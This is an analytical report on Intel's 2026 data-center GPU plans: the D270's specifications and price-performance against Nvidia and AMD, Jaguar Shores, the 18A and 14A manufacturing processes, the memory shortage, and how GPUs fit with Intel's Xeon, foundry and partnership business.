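For scientific work, Intel also compared the D270 with a relatively weak chip, Nvidia's Rubin, which does 33 trillion 64-bit calculations per second. AMD's MI430X, the supercomputer version of its newest chip, does up to 288 trillion. The D270 is faster than AMD's MI455X, which does only 5 trillion because AMD designed it for AI.

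Chipmakers' benchmarks generally need careful reading. AMD says the MI350P produces up to 4.2 times as many tokens per second per dollar as "the competition." According to the footnote, this is the best result from nine batch sizes, and the footnote lists two different Nvidia cards. Intel's "up to 5.9 times" is also a maximum. Until customers have MLPerf results for the D270 or have tried their own models on a sample, the card's bandwidth and memory capacity are a better guide to how it will handle language models.

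### Is it cheap enough?

Intel says the D-series suits the many customers who need a lot of memory at a reasonable price more than they need the fastest chip. Anil Nanduri, an Intel vice president, says the company wants to make high-capacity inference "practical to deploy and economical to scale." TechSpot notes that LPDDR5X and air cooling both save money.

HBM is becoming more expensive, which strengthens this argument. Zafar reports in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* that Bernstein, an investment research firm, expects HBM4 to cost $53 per gigabyte in 2027. At that price, 160 GB would cost about $8,500, and the 288 GB on each Rubin GPU about $15,300. Intel pays less per gigabyte for LPDDR5X, though its price has also risen.

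A slow chip has to be very cheap to be worth buying. As soon as Intel announced the D-series' figure of 1.3 PFLOPS, Tom's Hardware compared it with the 17.5 PFLOPS of each Rubin GPU. The following table shows the highest price at which a 160 GB D270 would give a customer as much per dollar as a Rubin rack at $7.8 million or AMD's server with eight MI350P cards. Each price has to cover both the card and its share of the server.

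| To match its rival in | Rubin rack | MI350P server |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 speed per dollar | $8,000 | $23,100 |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | $8,500 | $15,300 |
| Memory capacity per dollar | $60,200 | $45,500 |

Intel would find it very hard to match Rubin on speed or bandwidth, because $8,000 has to cover both the card and part of a server with its own CPUs and memory. Bernstein's higher estimate of $9.1 million per rack would raise the limits in the first column by only 17%. A customer who can keep a whole rack busy would therefore do better to buy the rack. Intel could compete more easily with AMD's MI350P. If the D270 and its share of a server cost $15,000, it would offer roughly the same bandwidth per dollar as the MI350P and three times as much memory per dollar.

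The cost of electricity doesn't change this comparison much. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a D270 running at full power all year would use about $300 of electricity and a Rubin GPU about $2,000, not counting cooling. Both amounts are small compared with the price of the hardware. Power efficiency matters more where a data center can't add chips because its power supply is limited.

Intel's advantage in memory capacity is also smaller than it looks in the table, because Nvidia uses cheap memory too. An NVL72 rack has up to 54 TB of LPDDR5X attached to its CPUs, or 750 GB for each GPU, and a fast link connects the CPUs to the GPUs. When an agent pauses, the system can move its KV cache to the LPDDR5X and free the HBM for other users. For a conversation of 128,000 tokens with Llama 3 70B, the cache takes up about 21 GB in FP8, and the link can return it to the HBM in well under a tenth of a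 second. A D270 could move the same cache to its server's memory over PCIe, but it would take about a third of a second each way.

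## What will Intel make next, and in whose factories?

Intel plans to follow Crescent Island with Jaguar Shores, a larger AI chip due in late 2027, according to leaks and rumors. If Demers starts a GPU from scratch, it will probably not go on sale until about 2030. Intel does not appear to have disclosed who manufactures Crescent Island, and Tan has not clearly committed to making later GPUs in Intel's own factories. Intel's 14A manufacturing process should reach high-volume production in 2028. Tan expects the shortage of memory chips to last at least until then.

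### Jaguar Shores

Before Intel canceled Falcon Shores, a large AI chip, it had planned to release it in late 2025, Fortune reported. When Intel presented its plans at a summit in Seoul in July 2025, it seemed to be aiming to release Jaguar Shores in 2026. TweakTown's *Intel's next-gen 'Jaguar Shores' Gaudi AI accelerator rumored to use new HBM4E* mentions that date but also reports a rumor that the chip will come out in the second half of 2027. A leaked roadmap published by Tom's Hardware also gives late 2027, with the warning that it is "subject to change." Intel does not appear to have confirmed a delay or announced a new date.

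Jaguar Shores was still part of Intel's plans in October 2026, when *Intel resets its AI accelerator roadmap* (Peddie, 2026) called it Intel's longer-term GPU architecture. But when Tan and Zinsner presented Intel's results to investors in July, they mentioned neither Jaguar Shores nor Crescent Island in their prepared remarks.

Memory is the best-supported detail of the design. At the Seoul summit, Intel showed a slide listing HBM4 from the Korean company SK hynix for Jaguar Shores, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel jumps to HBM4 with Jaguar Shores*. The later rumor is of HBM4E, a faster version, which would make sense if the chip is coming a year later. Intel has not said how many stacks the chip will use, but eight stacks of HBM4 would deliver about 13 TB per second, nearly nine times the D270's bandwidth. That would raise the limit for one user of a dense 70-billion-parameter model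 in FP8 from 21 tokens per second to about 187.

Other details are less certain. TrendForce's *Intel’s Jaguar Shores Reportedly Breaks Cover* (2025) says that images found by a journalist suggest Intel will make the chip on 18A and sell it as part of a complete rack. Such a rack would compete directly with Nvidia's NVL72 and AMD's Helios, or more likely their successors, and would need much faster links between chips than Crescent Island's PCIe connections.

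Intel also seems to have moved Jaguar Shores from its Gaudi family to its Xe GPUs. In Seoul it used the Gaudi brand for the chip, but the leaked roadmap lists it as Xe4, the GPU architecture after Xe3P. Peddie describes a general move from Gaudi to programmable Xe GPUs, although Intel still sells Gaudi 3. The change would help customers who adopt Crescent Island first, because their programs should need less work to run on another Xe GPU than on a new Gaudi.

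For now, Intel relies partly on another company's chip, the SN50, made by the American startup SambaNova. In August, Mohan and Jiang included it in their overview of Intel's accelerators for AI agents.

### A new GPU every year

When Intel announced Crescent Island in October 2025, it promised a new data-center GPU every year. More than a year later, the first one is not on general sale. If Crescent Island comes out in 2027, as TechSpot reported, and Jaguar Shores follows late that year, Intel will have released two chips in one year after none in 2026. Intel does not appear to have named a chip for 2028, so it is too early to judge whether it will keep to a yearly schedule.

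If a GPU takes four years to develop, a company that releases one every year needs four in development at once. This is expensive for Intel, which in July expected operating expenses of about $16.5 billion in 2026 for all its products and research. A cheaper method is to alternate new architectures with modest revisions that, for example, keep the same cores and add faster memory. Intel planned such a revision of Ponte Vecchio but canceled it.

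### Why a new design takes until about 2030

Developing a GPU usually takes around four years, though the stages overlap and their length varies a lot.

Designers first choose the programs a chip should run well, its power limit, its type of memory and its target price. Intel was apparently still at this stage with its later GPUs in February 2026, when Tan told Reuters that the company would define them after working with customers.

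Next, the architects decide how many cores the chip will have, how large its caches will be and how its matrix engines will work. They test these choices in a simulator, a program that imitates the planned chip. A poor decision here is hard to correct later. For instance, if they make the matrix engines too large for the memory to keep supplied, customers will pay for arithmetic units that sit idle most of the time. Definition and architecture together often take about a year.

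Engineers then write an exact description of the circuits in a special programming language, and other engineers check it for mistakes. This verification takes a lot of effort because nobody can repair a faulty circuit once the chip is made, although software can sometimes work around the fault. Meanwhile, a third team turns the description into a physical layout of transistors and wires. These steps may take another two years.

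The layout team needs a process design kit (PDK) from the factory. Killian (2026), in *Intel 14A Chip Process Advances Toward Production With PDK 0.9*, compares it to a rulebook and toolkit for building chips on one particular process. It gives the design software limits on how small and how close together the parts may be, and a description of how the transistors will behave. Moving a layout from a TSMC process to an Intel one therefore means redoing much of the physical design, so a company normally chooses its manufacturer years before it sells a chip.

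Once the layout is finished, the factory makes a set of masks, the stencils for printing the circuits, and processes the first wafers. This takes several months because each wafer goes through hundreds of steps. Engineers then test the first chips for faults that the simulations missed. If they find a serious one, they have to change some of the masks and wait months for new chips. Intel avoided this delay with Core Series 3, its latest family of PC processors. Tan and Zinsner said in July that it went on sale in its A-stepping, the first version of the silicon.

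The last stage is to send samples to customers, finish the software and increase production. Server makers test whether the card overheats or fails under constant load, and programmers tune their kernels on real hardware. Crescent Island reached this stage in the second half of 2026 and needs several more months.

Demers was due to start at Intel in late January 2026, so four years of work would end in early 2030. That matches PC Gamer's estimate that a GPU developed entirely under him would take until about the end of the decade. Neither date comes from an Intel schedule. Demers could finish sooner by reusing existing Xe cores, but then he would not have designed the architecture from the start.

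He can affect earlier products in smaller ways. Intel had named Jaguar Shores at least a year before he arrived, so its main features were probably settled, but he could still change its software, the versions on sale or the plans for its successor, or recommend canceling it.

### Gaming cards

Intel has denied that it will drop gaming cards but has said little else about their future. It does not appear to have announced a successor to the B580 and B570, or confirmed the reported cancellation of its next generation.

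Intel is still developing gaming GPUs that are built into its processors. Tan and Zinsner told investors in July about more than 40 computer designs with built-in Arc graphics and about the Arc G-Series, a new family of processors for handheld gaming systems. They did not mention graphics cards. The leaked roadmap lists a workstation version of Crescent Island for late 2026, but the chip lacks the 3D circuits that games need.

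Market conditions also give Intel little reason to hurry. In July, Intel expected PC sales to fall by more than 10% in 2026 because memory was scarce and expensive. A gaming card also needs its own memory, so Intel would have to charge more for the card or accept a smaller profit.

### Who makes Crescent Island?

Intel has published the chip's core count, cache sizes and power limit, but it does not appear to have named the manufacturer or the process.

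Intel's record suggests that TSMC will make the new GPUs, since it made the Arc cards, Gaudi and Ponte Vecchio's main computing tiles. Intel's own factories have also been short of capacity throughout 2026. According to Martin, Tan listed three causes in October: production on Intel 3, the process before 18A, was taking too long and yielding too few good chips; the industry was short of substrates, the boards that chips are mounted on inside a package; and an explosion at an Israeli factory had killed two workers and stopped production there. On the same call, Tan included foundries among the suppliers he thanked, so Intel still buys some of its chips from other manufacturers.

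On the other hand, Zinsner said in January that Intel was giving data-center products priority in its own factories where possible, and buying more wafers from outside for PC chips. Crescent Island is a data-center product, so this policy could favor making it in-house. But Intel needs those factories for Xeon, and could sell more Xeons if it had more capacity. TSMC seems somewhat more likely to make Crescent Island, but this is only a guess.

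### Will Intel make its own GPUs?

HotHardware and Zuhair reported in February that Intel would make its future GPUs in its own factories, but they based this on a vague reply Tan gave on stage.

Tan's later remarks don't settle the question either. In July he said Intel was the only company that could "design, manufacture and build" everything from CPUs and GPUs to custom chips, but he did not commit it to making any particular GPU. Unless Intel names a chip and a manufacturing process, the February reports are best read as describing an ambition.

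Intel has good reasons to try making its GPUs in its own factories. It would keep the profit that TSMC now earns from making Intel's chips, and a successful GPU would help persuade other companies to use Intel's factories. American customers might also prefer a chip made in the United States.

18A is the obvious choice for a GPU in the next year or two. According to Tan and Zinsner, Intel raised 18A output by more than 50% in the second quarter of 2026, to about 25% above its target. It also launched its first server CPU made on 18A. On November 18 Tan said that Intel had signed its first outside customer for the process. *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unnamed company will use 18A-P, an improved version that entered risk production in June. In risk production, a factory makes small batches to show that a process works before mass production. The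 Japanese chip designer Socionext had already said in August that it would use 18A-P, so it isn't clear why Tan called this customer the first.

These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about large AI chips. Much of Intel's 18A output has gone into laptop processors, which generally use small dies. Yields are lower for large GPU dies, so a process that is profitable for laptops may be too expensive for GPUs. Intel could reduce this problem by building the GPU from several smaller tiles, but then it would have to join them reliably, which it found difficult with Ponte Vecchio.

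TSMC could also make the dies, while Intel connects them to one another and to the memory. Intel could then truthfully say that it built the GPU in its own factories, even though TSMC made the most important part. Intel's packaging technology for this, EMIB, links neighboring dies through small pieces of silicon set into the substrate. Intel plans to start high-volume production of a newer version, EMIB-T, for customers in 2027. That would fit the rumored date of Jaguar Shores, which will need advanced packaging for its HBM. EMIB also depends on the substrates that are now scarce.

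### When will 14A be ready?

14A would suit a GPU due around 2030 better than 18A. 快科技's *英特尔14A制程计划公布* (2026) reports that a chip made on 14A should use 25% to 35% less power than one on the previous process at the same speed, which means 33% to 54% more calculations per watt. Based on peak figures, Rubin does about twice as many FP8 calculations per watt as the D270, and that gain could close a large part of such a gap. But Nvidia will also be using better processes by then.

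Intel's remarks in January, July and December give this schedule:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| By July 2026 | Intel completes version 0.5 of the PDK |
| October 2026 | Intel releases version 0.9 |
| Second half of 2026 to first half of 2027 | Outside customers choose their manufacturers |
| Soon after December 2026 | Intel releases version 1.0 |
| Second half of 2027 | Risk production of Intel's own chips |
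| 2028 | High-volume production |

Killian says Intel checked the rules in version 0.9 against test chips, so designers can now start on complex commercial products. They can finalize the details with version 1.0.

Reuters seemed to give a much earlier date in its February report on Tan, which mentioned customers' interest in 14A and said that volume manufacturing would likely ramp up in 2026. This can't have meant mass production on 14A, because five months later Intel had finished only version 0.5 of the PDK, which is too early for customers to complete a design.

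The sentence may have referred to 18A, which Intel was already ramping up in 2026. Or Tan may have been talking about customers' orders, which Intel needs before it can plan its factories. In January, Tan and Zinsner had said that firm decisions would start in the second half of 2026, and a reporter could easily have shortened a remark about volume commitments to "volume manufacturing." A delay from 2026 to 2028 is the least likely explanation, because Intel's own statements about 14A are consistent with one another.

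Intel took a financial risk when it set a 2028 date for high-volume 14A production. In June, *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reported that Intel had canceled factories in three countries, had then run out of capacity, and would decide during 2026 what to build next. A month later, Tan told investors that Intel had decided to "fully commit" to the 2028 plan. Intel also raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to more than $20 billion. In January, it had expected to spend no more than the $17.7 billion it spent in 2025.

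快科技 reports that Tesla had confirmed by early December that it would use 14A for its Terafab project, and that Nvidia, Apple, AMD and others are evaluating the process. Intel named no new outside customer for high-volume 14A production in its October earnings release (Blackwood, 2026, *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results*).

Intel has not said which of its own products will use 14A first. If Demers's team defined a GPU in 2026 and began its physical layout in 2028, it would have a finished PDK and a process entering mass production. On that schedule, Intel could make the GPU itself, but its factories might not have enough room for it alongside Xeon and outside customers' chips.

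### The memory shortage

Even with enough processor dies, Intel can't sell a GPU without memory. Tan said at the Cisco summit that he expected no relief from the memory shortage before 2028. In July he told investors that memory, wafers and substrates would remain scarce for the foreseeable future. Martin reports that by October the shortage had made PCs so expensive that Intel expected its PC revenue to fall by 20% in one quarter.

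Crescent Island uses LPDDR5X instead of HBM, the scarcest type of memory, but both are kinds of DRAM, the main working memory of almost all computers. The same few companies make HBM, LPDDR5X and ordinary PC memory from similar wafers, so when they use more wafers for HBM, they have fewer for the rest. Phone makers also need LPDDR5X, and so does Nvidia, whose NVL72 racks can each hold as much of it as about 340 of Intel's D270 cards.

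Intel needs little memory by comparison. Building 100,000 cards with 160 GB each would take 16 million GB, about as much as 1.3 million phones with 12 GB each. Intel can probably get that much if it pays enough, so price is a bigger concern than quantity.

Each $1 increase in the price of a gigabyte of memory adds $160 to the cost of Intel's own card and $480 to that of a partner's largest card. If LPDDR5X rose from a hypothetical $10 per gigabyte to $20, the memory would cost $3,200 instead of $1,600 for the smaller card, and $9,600 instead of $4,800 for the larger. The shortage therefore most affects the 480 GB version, which is also the most attractive for long agent conversations. Intel's partners would presumably have to buy the memory for it and might decide to offer less memory.

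The shortage also makes Crescent Island's rivals more expensive. At the HBM4 price that Bernstein forecasts for 2027, using LPDDR5X at $20 per gigabyte instead of HBM4 would still save Intel about $5,300 per card. Crescent Island will lose part of this price advantage if LPDDR5X prices rise faster than HBM prices.

Jaguar Shores will not have this advantage, because it needs HBM. If it arrives in late 2027, Intel will be buying HBM before Tan expects any relief, and competing with Nvidia and AMD, which order far more. Intel's 2025 slide identifies SK hynix as a supplier, but Intel does not appear to have said how much memory it has reserved or at what price.

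## How do GPUs fit with the rest of Intel's business?

GPUs were a small part of Intel's business in 2026. Its growth came from Xeon server CPUs. Customers ordered these faster than Intel could make them, partly because AI agents need CPUs as well as GPUs. Tan said very little about GPUs in his prepared remarks to investors in April and July. Intel also supplies CPUs for Nvidia's GPU systems, works with the accelerator maker SambaNova and designs custom chips for other companies. All of this overlaps with its own GPU plans. Intel does not appear to have published its GPU revenue or named a buyer for the D-series.

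### What Intel sold in 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, Intel's revenue rose 21% from a year earlier to $16.5 billion. The Data Center and AI group, which sells Xeon and is responsible for the D-series, grew 78%. According to Blackwood, Zinsner called this Intel's strongest data-center growth in 15 years. The group's growth had sped up in each quarter of the year:

| Quarter of 2026 | Total revenue | Data Center and AI | Growth from a year earlier | PCs and physical AI |
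|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $13.6 billion | $5.1 billion | 22% | $7.7 billion |
| Second | $16.1 billion | $6.3 billion | 59% | $8.9 billion |
| Third | $16.5 billion | $7.3 billion | 78% | $8.1 billion |

Xeon brings in most of the data-center group's revenue, though the group's name could suggest that it sells many AI accelerators. Zinsner told investors in July that Intel's "AI-driven businesses" contributed about 70% of revenue. That would be about $11 billion, far more than the whole group took in, so the figure must include other products, presumably PC processors with circuits for running small AI models. Investors can't use it to judge GPU sales.

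Xeon is also very profitable. The data-center group's operating profit was $2.5 billion in the second quarter, or 40% of its revenue, up from 31% in the first. Tan and Zinsner credited price increases, a more expensive mix of products and better yields for Intel's rising margins.

Intel Foundry reported revenue of $6.7 billion in the third quarter, but nearly all of it came from making Intel's own chips. In the second quarter, outside customers paid it only $293 million, and it had an operating loss of $2.1 billion. Xeon's profits therefore have to support an expensive manufacturing business as well as any new GPUs.

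### Why agents need CPUs

A chatbot gives a CPU little to do. The CPU receives the question, turns the text into tokens and sends back the answer, while the GPU does nearly all the calculation. An agent, by contrast, works in a loop. The model, running on a GPU, writes an instruction, such as a command to test a program, search a database or open a web page. A CPU carries it out, and the software adds the result to the prompt. The GPU then processes the result and generates the next instruction.

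Buying better GPUs can increase the need for CPUs. Suppose 1,000 coding agents each spend 10 seconds writing code and then 20 seconds testing it on two CPU cores. At any moment, about two-thirds of them are running tests, so the operator needs about 1,333 cores. If faster GPUs cut the writing time to 5 seconds, 80% of the agents will be running tests, and the operator will need 1,600 cores.

Training agents also requires CPUs. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same kinds of tasks many times, and the training program rewards the attempts that succeed. If the task is to write software, CPUs have to run the code from each attempt to test whether it works.

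Intel now promotes Xeon for this work. It argues that data centers should judge a rack by how many agents it can run at once without making them wait too long. In October Intel presented racks that each have more than 46,000 Xeon cores and use about 133 kilowatts, or 2.9 watts per core. In the example above, such a rack could run the tests for about 34,500 agents.

Intel has an interest in saying that AI needs more CPUs, but its sales support the claim. An executive at a company that builds systems with Intel chips also supports it, and told Martin that autonomous agents are creating a need for one CPU per GPU. Nvidia's NVL72 rack has one CPU for every two GPUs, and AMD's Helios has one for every four. Both racks use their makers' own CPUs, so Intel has to share the growth. AMD's data-center revenue, which includes GPUs, rose 97% in the third quarter.

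The same executive said his corporate customers were not yet building data centers for such agents, though he expected them to move more inference into their own data centers. He had not seen the CPU shortage that Intel described, and suspected that the largest cloud companies were trying to buy everything available. Intel designed the D-series partly for ordinary corporate servers, so many of its intended customers may not need it for agents yet.

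### The fall in Intel's share price

Intel's shares fell 28.6% on October 30, the day after it published its third-quarter results (陈, 2026, *惨烈！英特尔狂泻近29%，英伟达重挫超4%*). The main cause was its PC forecast. *Intel Earnings* (Colello, 2026) reports that Intel expected PC unit sales to fall 12% in 2026 and another 10% in 2027, leaving them about 21% below their 2025 level. PCs still provide 50% to 60% of Intel's revenue in a normal quarter.

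Intel forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $15 billion to $16 billion. Sources disagree about how far this was below expectations. Colello puts analysts' average estimate at $17.3 billion, while *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record* (Martin, 2026) puts it at $15.61 billion, only slightly above the middle of Intel's range. Intel also forecast earnings of 25 cents per share, excluding certain items, well below the 44 cents analysts had expected.

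The forecast was better for the rest of the company. Intel expected PC revenue to fall by 20%, or about $1.6 billion, from the third quarter to the fourth. But the midpoint of its forecast for total revenue was only $1 billion below the third quarter, so it must have expected its other businesses to grow by roughly $600 million, even though the explosion at its Israeli factory would cost it about $300 million in revenue.

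Some of the fall was part of a general sell-off of AI shares that day. An index of chip companies lost 7.2%, while AMD fell by 10.9% and Nvidia by 4.2%. Colello thought the outlook largely justified the drop in Intel's shares, and lowered his estimate of their fair value from $105 to $85. He did not mention Intel's GPUs.

A long PC slump could still affect Intel's GPUs. Intel's PC group earned an operating profit of $2.3 billion in the second quarter, almost as much as the data-center group. If that profit shrinks, Intel will have less money for products that do not yet sell.

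### What Tan told investors about GPUs

In January, shortly before the Cisco summit, Tan told investors that he wanted to develop CPUs and GPUs in close coordination. His prepared remarks for the next two quarters focused on CPUs.

On April 23, Tan said that discussion of high-performance computing had for years focused almost entirely on GPUs and other accelerators, but that the CPU was now "reasserting itself as the indispensable foundation of the AI era." He still considered accelerators central to the most advanced AI, and promised that Intel would "participate, innovate and partner" in that market. His only example was Intel's work with SambaNova. He did not mention Crescent Island or Demers, according to the text of his and Zinsner's remarks.

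In his July 23 remarks, Tan mentioned GPUs once, in a list of products that Intel can design and manufacture. He ended by naming two priorities, the x86 CPU business and Intel Foundry. Zinsner then named four newer markets, not including GPUs, that could each soon bring in billions of dollars a year: physical AI, custom chips, advanced packaging, and manufacturing for outside customers. In the results release that Intel (2026) published the same day, Tan listed CPUs, custom chips, packaging, and the foundry as sources of growth.

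Intel named the D-series in its October results release. Blackwood reports that the company presented it, the next Xeon and a family of PC processors as complementary products for agents and business computing. But in his statement, Tan called increasing the supply of Xeon the immediate priority. Martin's account of the October 29 call describes factory problems, server demand and the PC slowdown, and includes no remark by Tan about GPUs. A news article covers only part of such a call, so Tan may have discussed GPUs in his speech or in answer to analysts. The April and July documents also leave out the question sessions.

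Chief executives naturally talk mostly about products that are already selling, so Tan's brevity is weak evidence of how hard Intel is working on GPUs. Zinsner's list is stronger evidence because it was about future revenue and included a foundry business that outside customers barely use yet. If Intel had expected the D-series to bring in billions of dollars soon, Zinsner would probably have included it.

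### Selling CPUs to Nvidia

In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel at $23.28 per share, which gave it about 215 million shares. At Colello's fair value estimate, those shares would be worth about $18 billion. The companies also agreed to develop two kinds of products together.

One planned product is a custom Xeon CPU for data centers that will exchange data with Nvidia's GPUs over Nvidia's NVLink, which is much faster than the PCIe connection Intel's CPUs normally use. Nvidia plans to build these CPUs into its AI systems, so Intel could earn money from racks whose CPUs now all come from Nvidia.

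The other product is a PC processor that combines Intel's CPU cores with an Nvidia RTX GPU in one package. Intel's current PC processors use its own Arc graphics. The new chips will probably go into more expensive PCs, where buyers care most about graphics, and Arc will remain in cheaper ones. Intel would then earn less from its best Arc designs, but it would still need a GPU architecture for the cheaper PCs and could keep using the same basic technology in data centers.

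Intel already sells CPUs for some Nvidia systems. Zinsner said in April that Nvidia had chosen Xeon 6 as the CPU for its DGX Rubin NVL8, which has eight Rubin GPUs. If a customer buys this system instead of a server with eight D270s, Intel still earns money from the Xeons.

Selling Xeons for Nvidia's systems reduces Intel's risk if its own GPUs fail, but it also weakens the case for making them. Nvidia sells so many GPUs that supplying Xeons for even a small share of its systems could bring Intel a lot of revenue. To sell the D-series, Intel would have to win new customers, persuade them to trust its software and probably accept a low price. When it announced the Nvidia agreement, Intel said it would keep offering its own GPUs.

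### SambaNova's accelerators

Intel's partnership with SambaNova overlaps more directly with the D-series, because SambaNova also makes chips for inference. In April the companies announced a multiyear project to combine SambaNova's accelerators with Xeon 6. By July they had presented systems with the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn.

Tan calls the approach "disaggregated inference," which means running prefill (processing the prompt) and decode (generating the reply) on different chips. The prefill chip sends the KV cache to the decode chip. Crescent Island would suit prefill, and a chip with faster memory could handle decode.

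Moving the cache takes little time compared with processing the prompt. For Llama 3 70B, the cache for a 10,000-token prompt takes up about 1.6 GB in FP8. Sending it over a PCIe link takes about 26 milliseconds, while a D270 needs at least 1.1 seconds to process the prompt. The transfer would add 2% or 3% to the wait before the first word, and the user would get the rest of the reply faster.

In such a system, SambaNova's SN50 chip could make up for Crescent Island's slow memory. But Zinsner described the April project as combining SambaNova's chips with Xeon, without an Intel GPU. If the SN50 can handle both phases well, customers will have less reason to add a D-series card. Intel would still sell the CPU, but SambaNova would sell the accelerator.

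### Custom chips

Intel's revenue from designing custom chips nearly doubled year over year in the first quarter of 2026 and nearly tripled in the second. Intel did not give the amounts in its remarks, so the business may still be fairly small. In July, Tan mentioned a new agreement to work on a security processor for Fortinet, which makes network security equipment.

Custom chips are less risky for Intel to design than GPUs for general sale. With a GPU, Intel has to guess years ahead what many companies will want, pay for the development and then find buyers. A custom chip has an intended buyer from the start, who specifies what it should do and usually pays for part of the design, though Intel still has to deliver a good chip on time.

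Tan plans to expand the custom chip business from networking chips to processors and "eventually accelerators." Those accelerators could compete with Intel's GPUs, because a cloud company large enough to buy tens of thousands of D-series cards could also pay for an accelerator designed around its own models. Intel could offer either one, and it could reuse parts of its GPUs, such as the matrix engines, in custom chips to recover some of their cost even if the cards sold poorly.

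### A complete range or a distraction?

Intel argues that customers will want several kinds of chips and that it can supply them together. An AI agent could use a Xeon to search files and run programs, a D-series GPU to read long prompts, and a specialized accelerator to generate its output quickly. Intel would provide common software to send each job to the right chip.

A tested server from one supplier could be most useful to companies without many AI engineers, because they wouldn't have to make parts from several companies work together. Intel would also sell Xeons with each GPU server.

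GPUs could also help protect Intel's Xeon CPU business. The largest AI customers increasingly buy complete racks, which Nvidia and AMD can fill with their own CPUs. Without a competitive accelerator, Intel depends on other companies to choose Xeon, as Nvidia did for the NVL8.

The D-series does not yet give Intel much of this protection. It plugs into a standard PCIe slot, so customers can put it in a server with AMD CPUs, and they can put another company's accelerator in a server with Xeons. Intel's software may make the card easier to use with Xeons, but the published specifications don't list a faster connection between the two.

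The case against GPUs is that Intel already can't make enough Xeons. Money spent on making more of them should bring a return fairly soon, while the D-series has to compete with established rivals. In August Intel sold new shares to fund expansion, raising $20 billion according to Martin and $23 billion according to Blackwood. The difference would match the extra 15% of the shares that banks handling such a sale can often buy. Tan said Intel was using the money to increase manufacturing capacity.

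How much the GPUs compete with Xeon for factory space depends on who makes them. If TSMC makes Crescent Island, it takes no wafers from Xeon. Both products would still need substrates, which are scarce, especially for large, complex packages. A future GPU made by Intel would compete more with Xeon for space. The PC slump could free some capacity on 18A, which Intel uses for both PC and server chips, but not on Intel 3, which it uses for Xeon 6.

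Intel has not published how many engineers work on its GPUs. Tan hired Demers, but *Intel CEO* (Kovar, 2026) links to a CRN report that Intel confirmed layoffs in its data-center group shortly before the July results. Those layoffs may not have affected GPU engineers. Intel also needs designers for the next generations of Xeon, and Tan acknowledged in July that the company still had to improve its server products.

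Selling GPUs also conflicts with Intel Foundry's goal of manufacturing chips for Nvidia and AMD, which might hesitate to share their plans with a competitor. The D-series is probably too small to worry them much, and AMD is already evaluating Intel's 14A process even though the two companies compete in CPUs. The problem could get worse if Jaguar Shores succeeds.

In 2026 Intel put Xeon first. The D-series can still make sense, because a modest card with cheap memory and reused GPU technology may cost fairly little to develop. The case for spending more is weaker until customers buy the card. A chip meant to compete with Nvidia's racks would need much more money, and Intel could probably earn a safer return by making more CPUs for those racks.

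### GPU revenue and customers

Intel reports revenue for its data-center and PC groups but does not appear to give a separate figure for GPUs. Such a figure would be hard to define, since most Intel GPUs are built into PC processors and have no separate price. Intel could report sales of graphics cards and data-center accelerators, but in its April and July remarks it gave growth rates only for custom chips.

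Without mass shipments, the D-series could not have contributed much revenue by the end of the third quarter. To make up 10% of the data-center group's current revenue, it would have to bring in about $730 million a quarter, or 73,000 cards at a hypothetical price of $10,000 each. Intel forecast $500 million in Gaudi sales for all of 2024 and missed that target. Even $500 million would be less than 2% of the group's annual revenue at its current pace.

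Intel has named large customers for Xeon, including Google, which signed a long-term agreement, and Oracle, which plans to use the next generation in its cloud. It does not appear to have named any for the D-series, though some of the companies testing samples may buy it.

Intel has also demonstrated software support for Meta's Muse Spark Open model on the D-series and Xeon. That could help Intel sell the card to companies that want to run the model, but it does not mean Meta has agreed to buy any.
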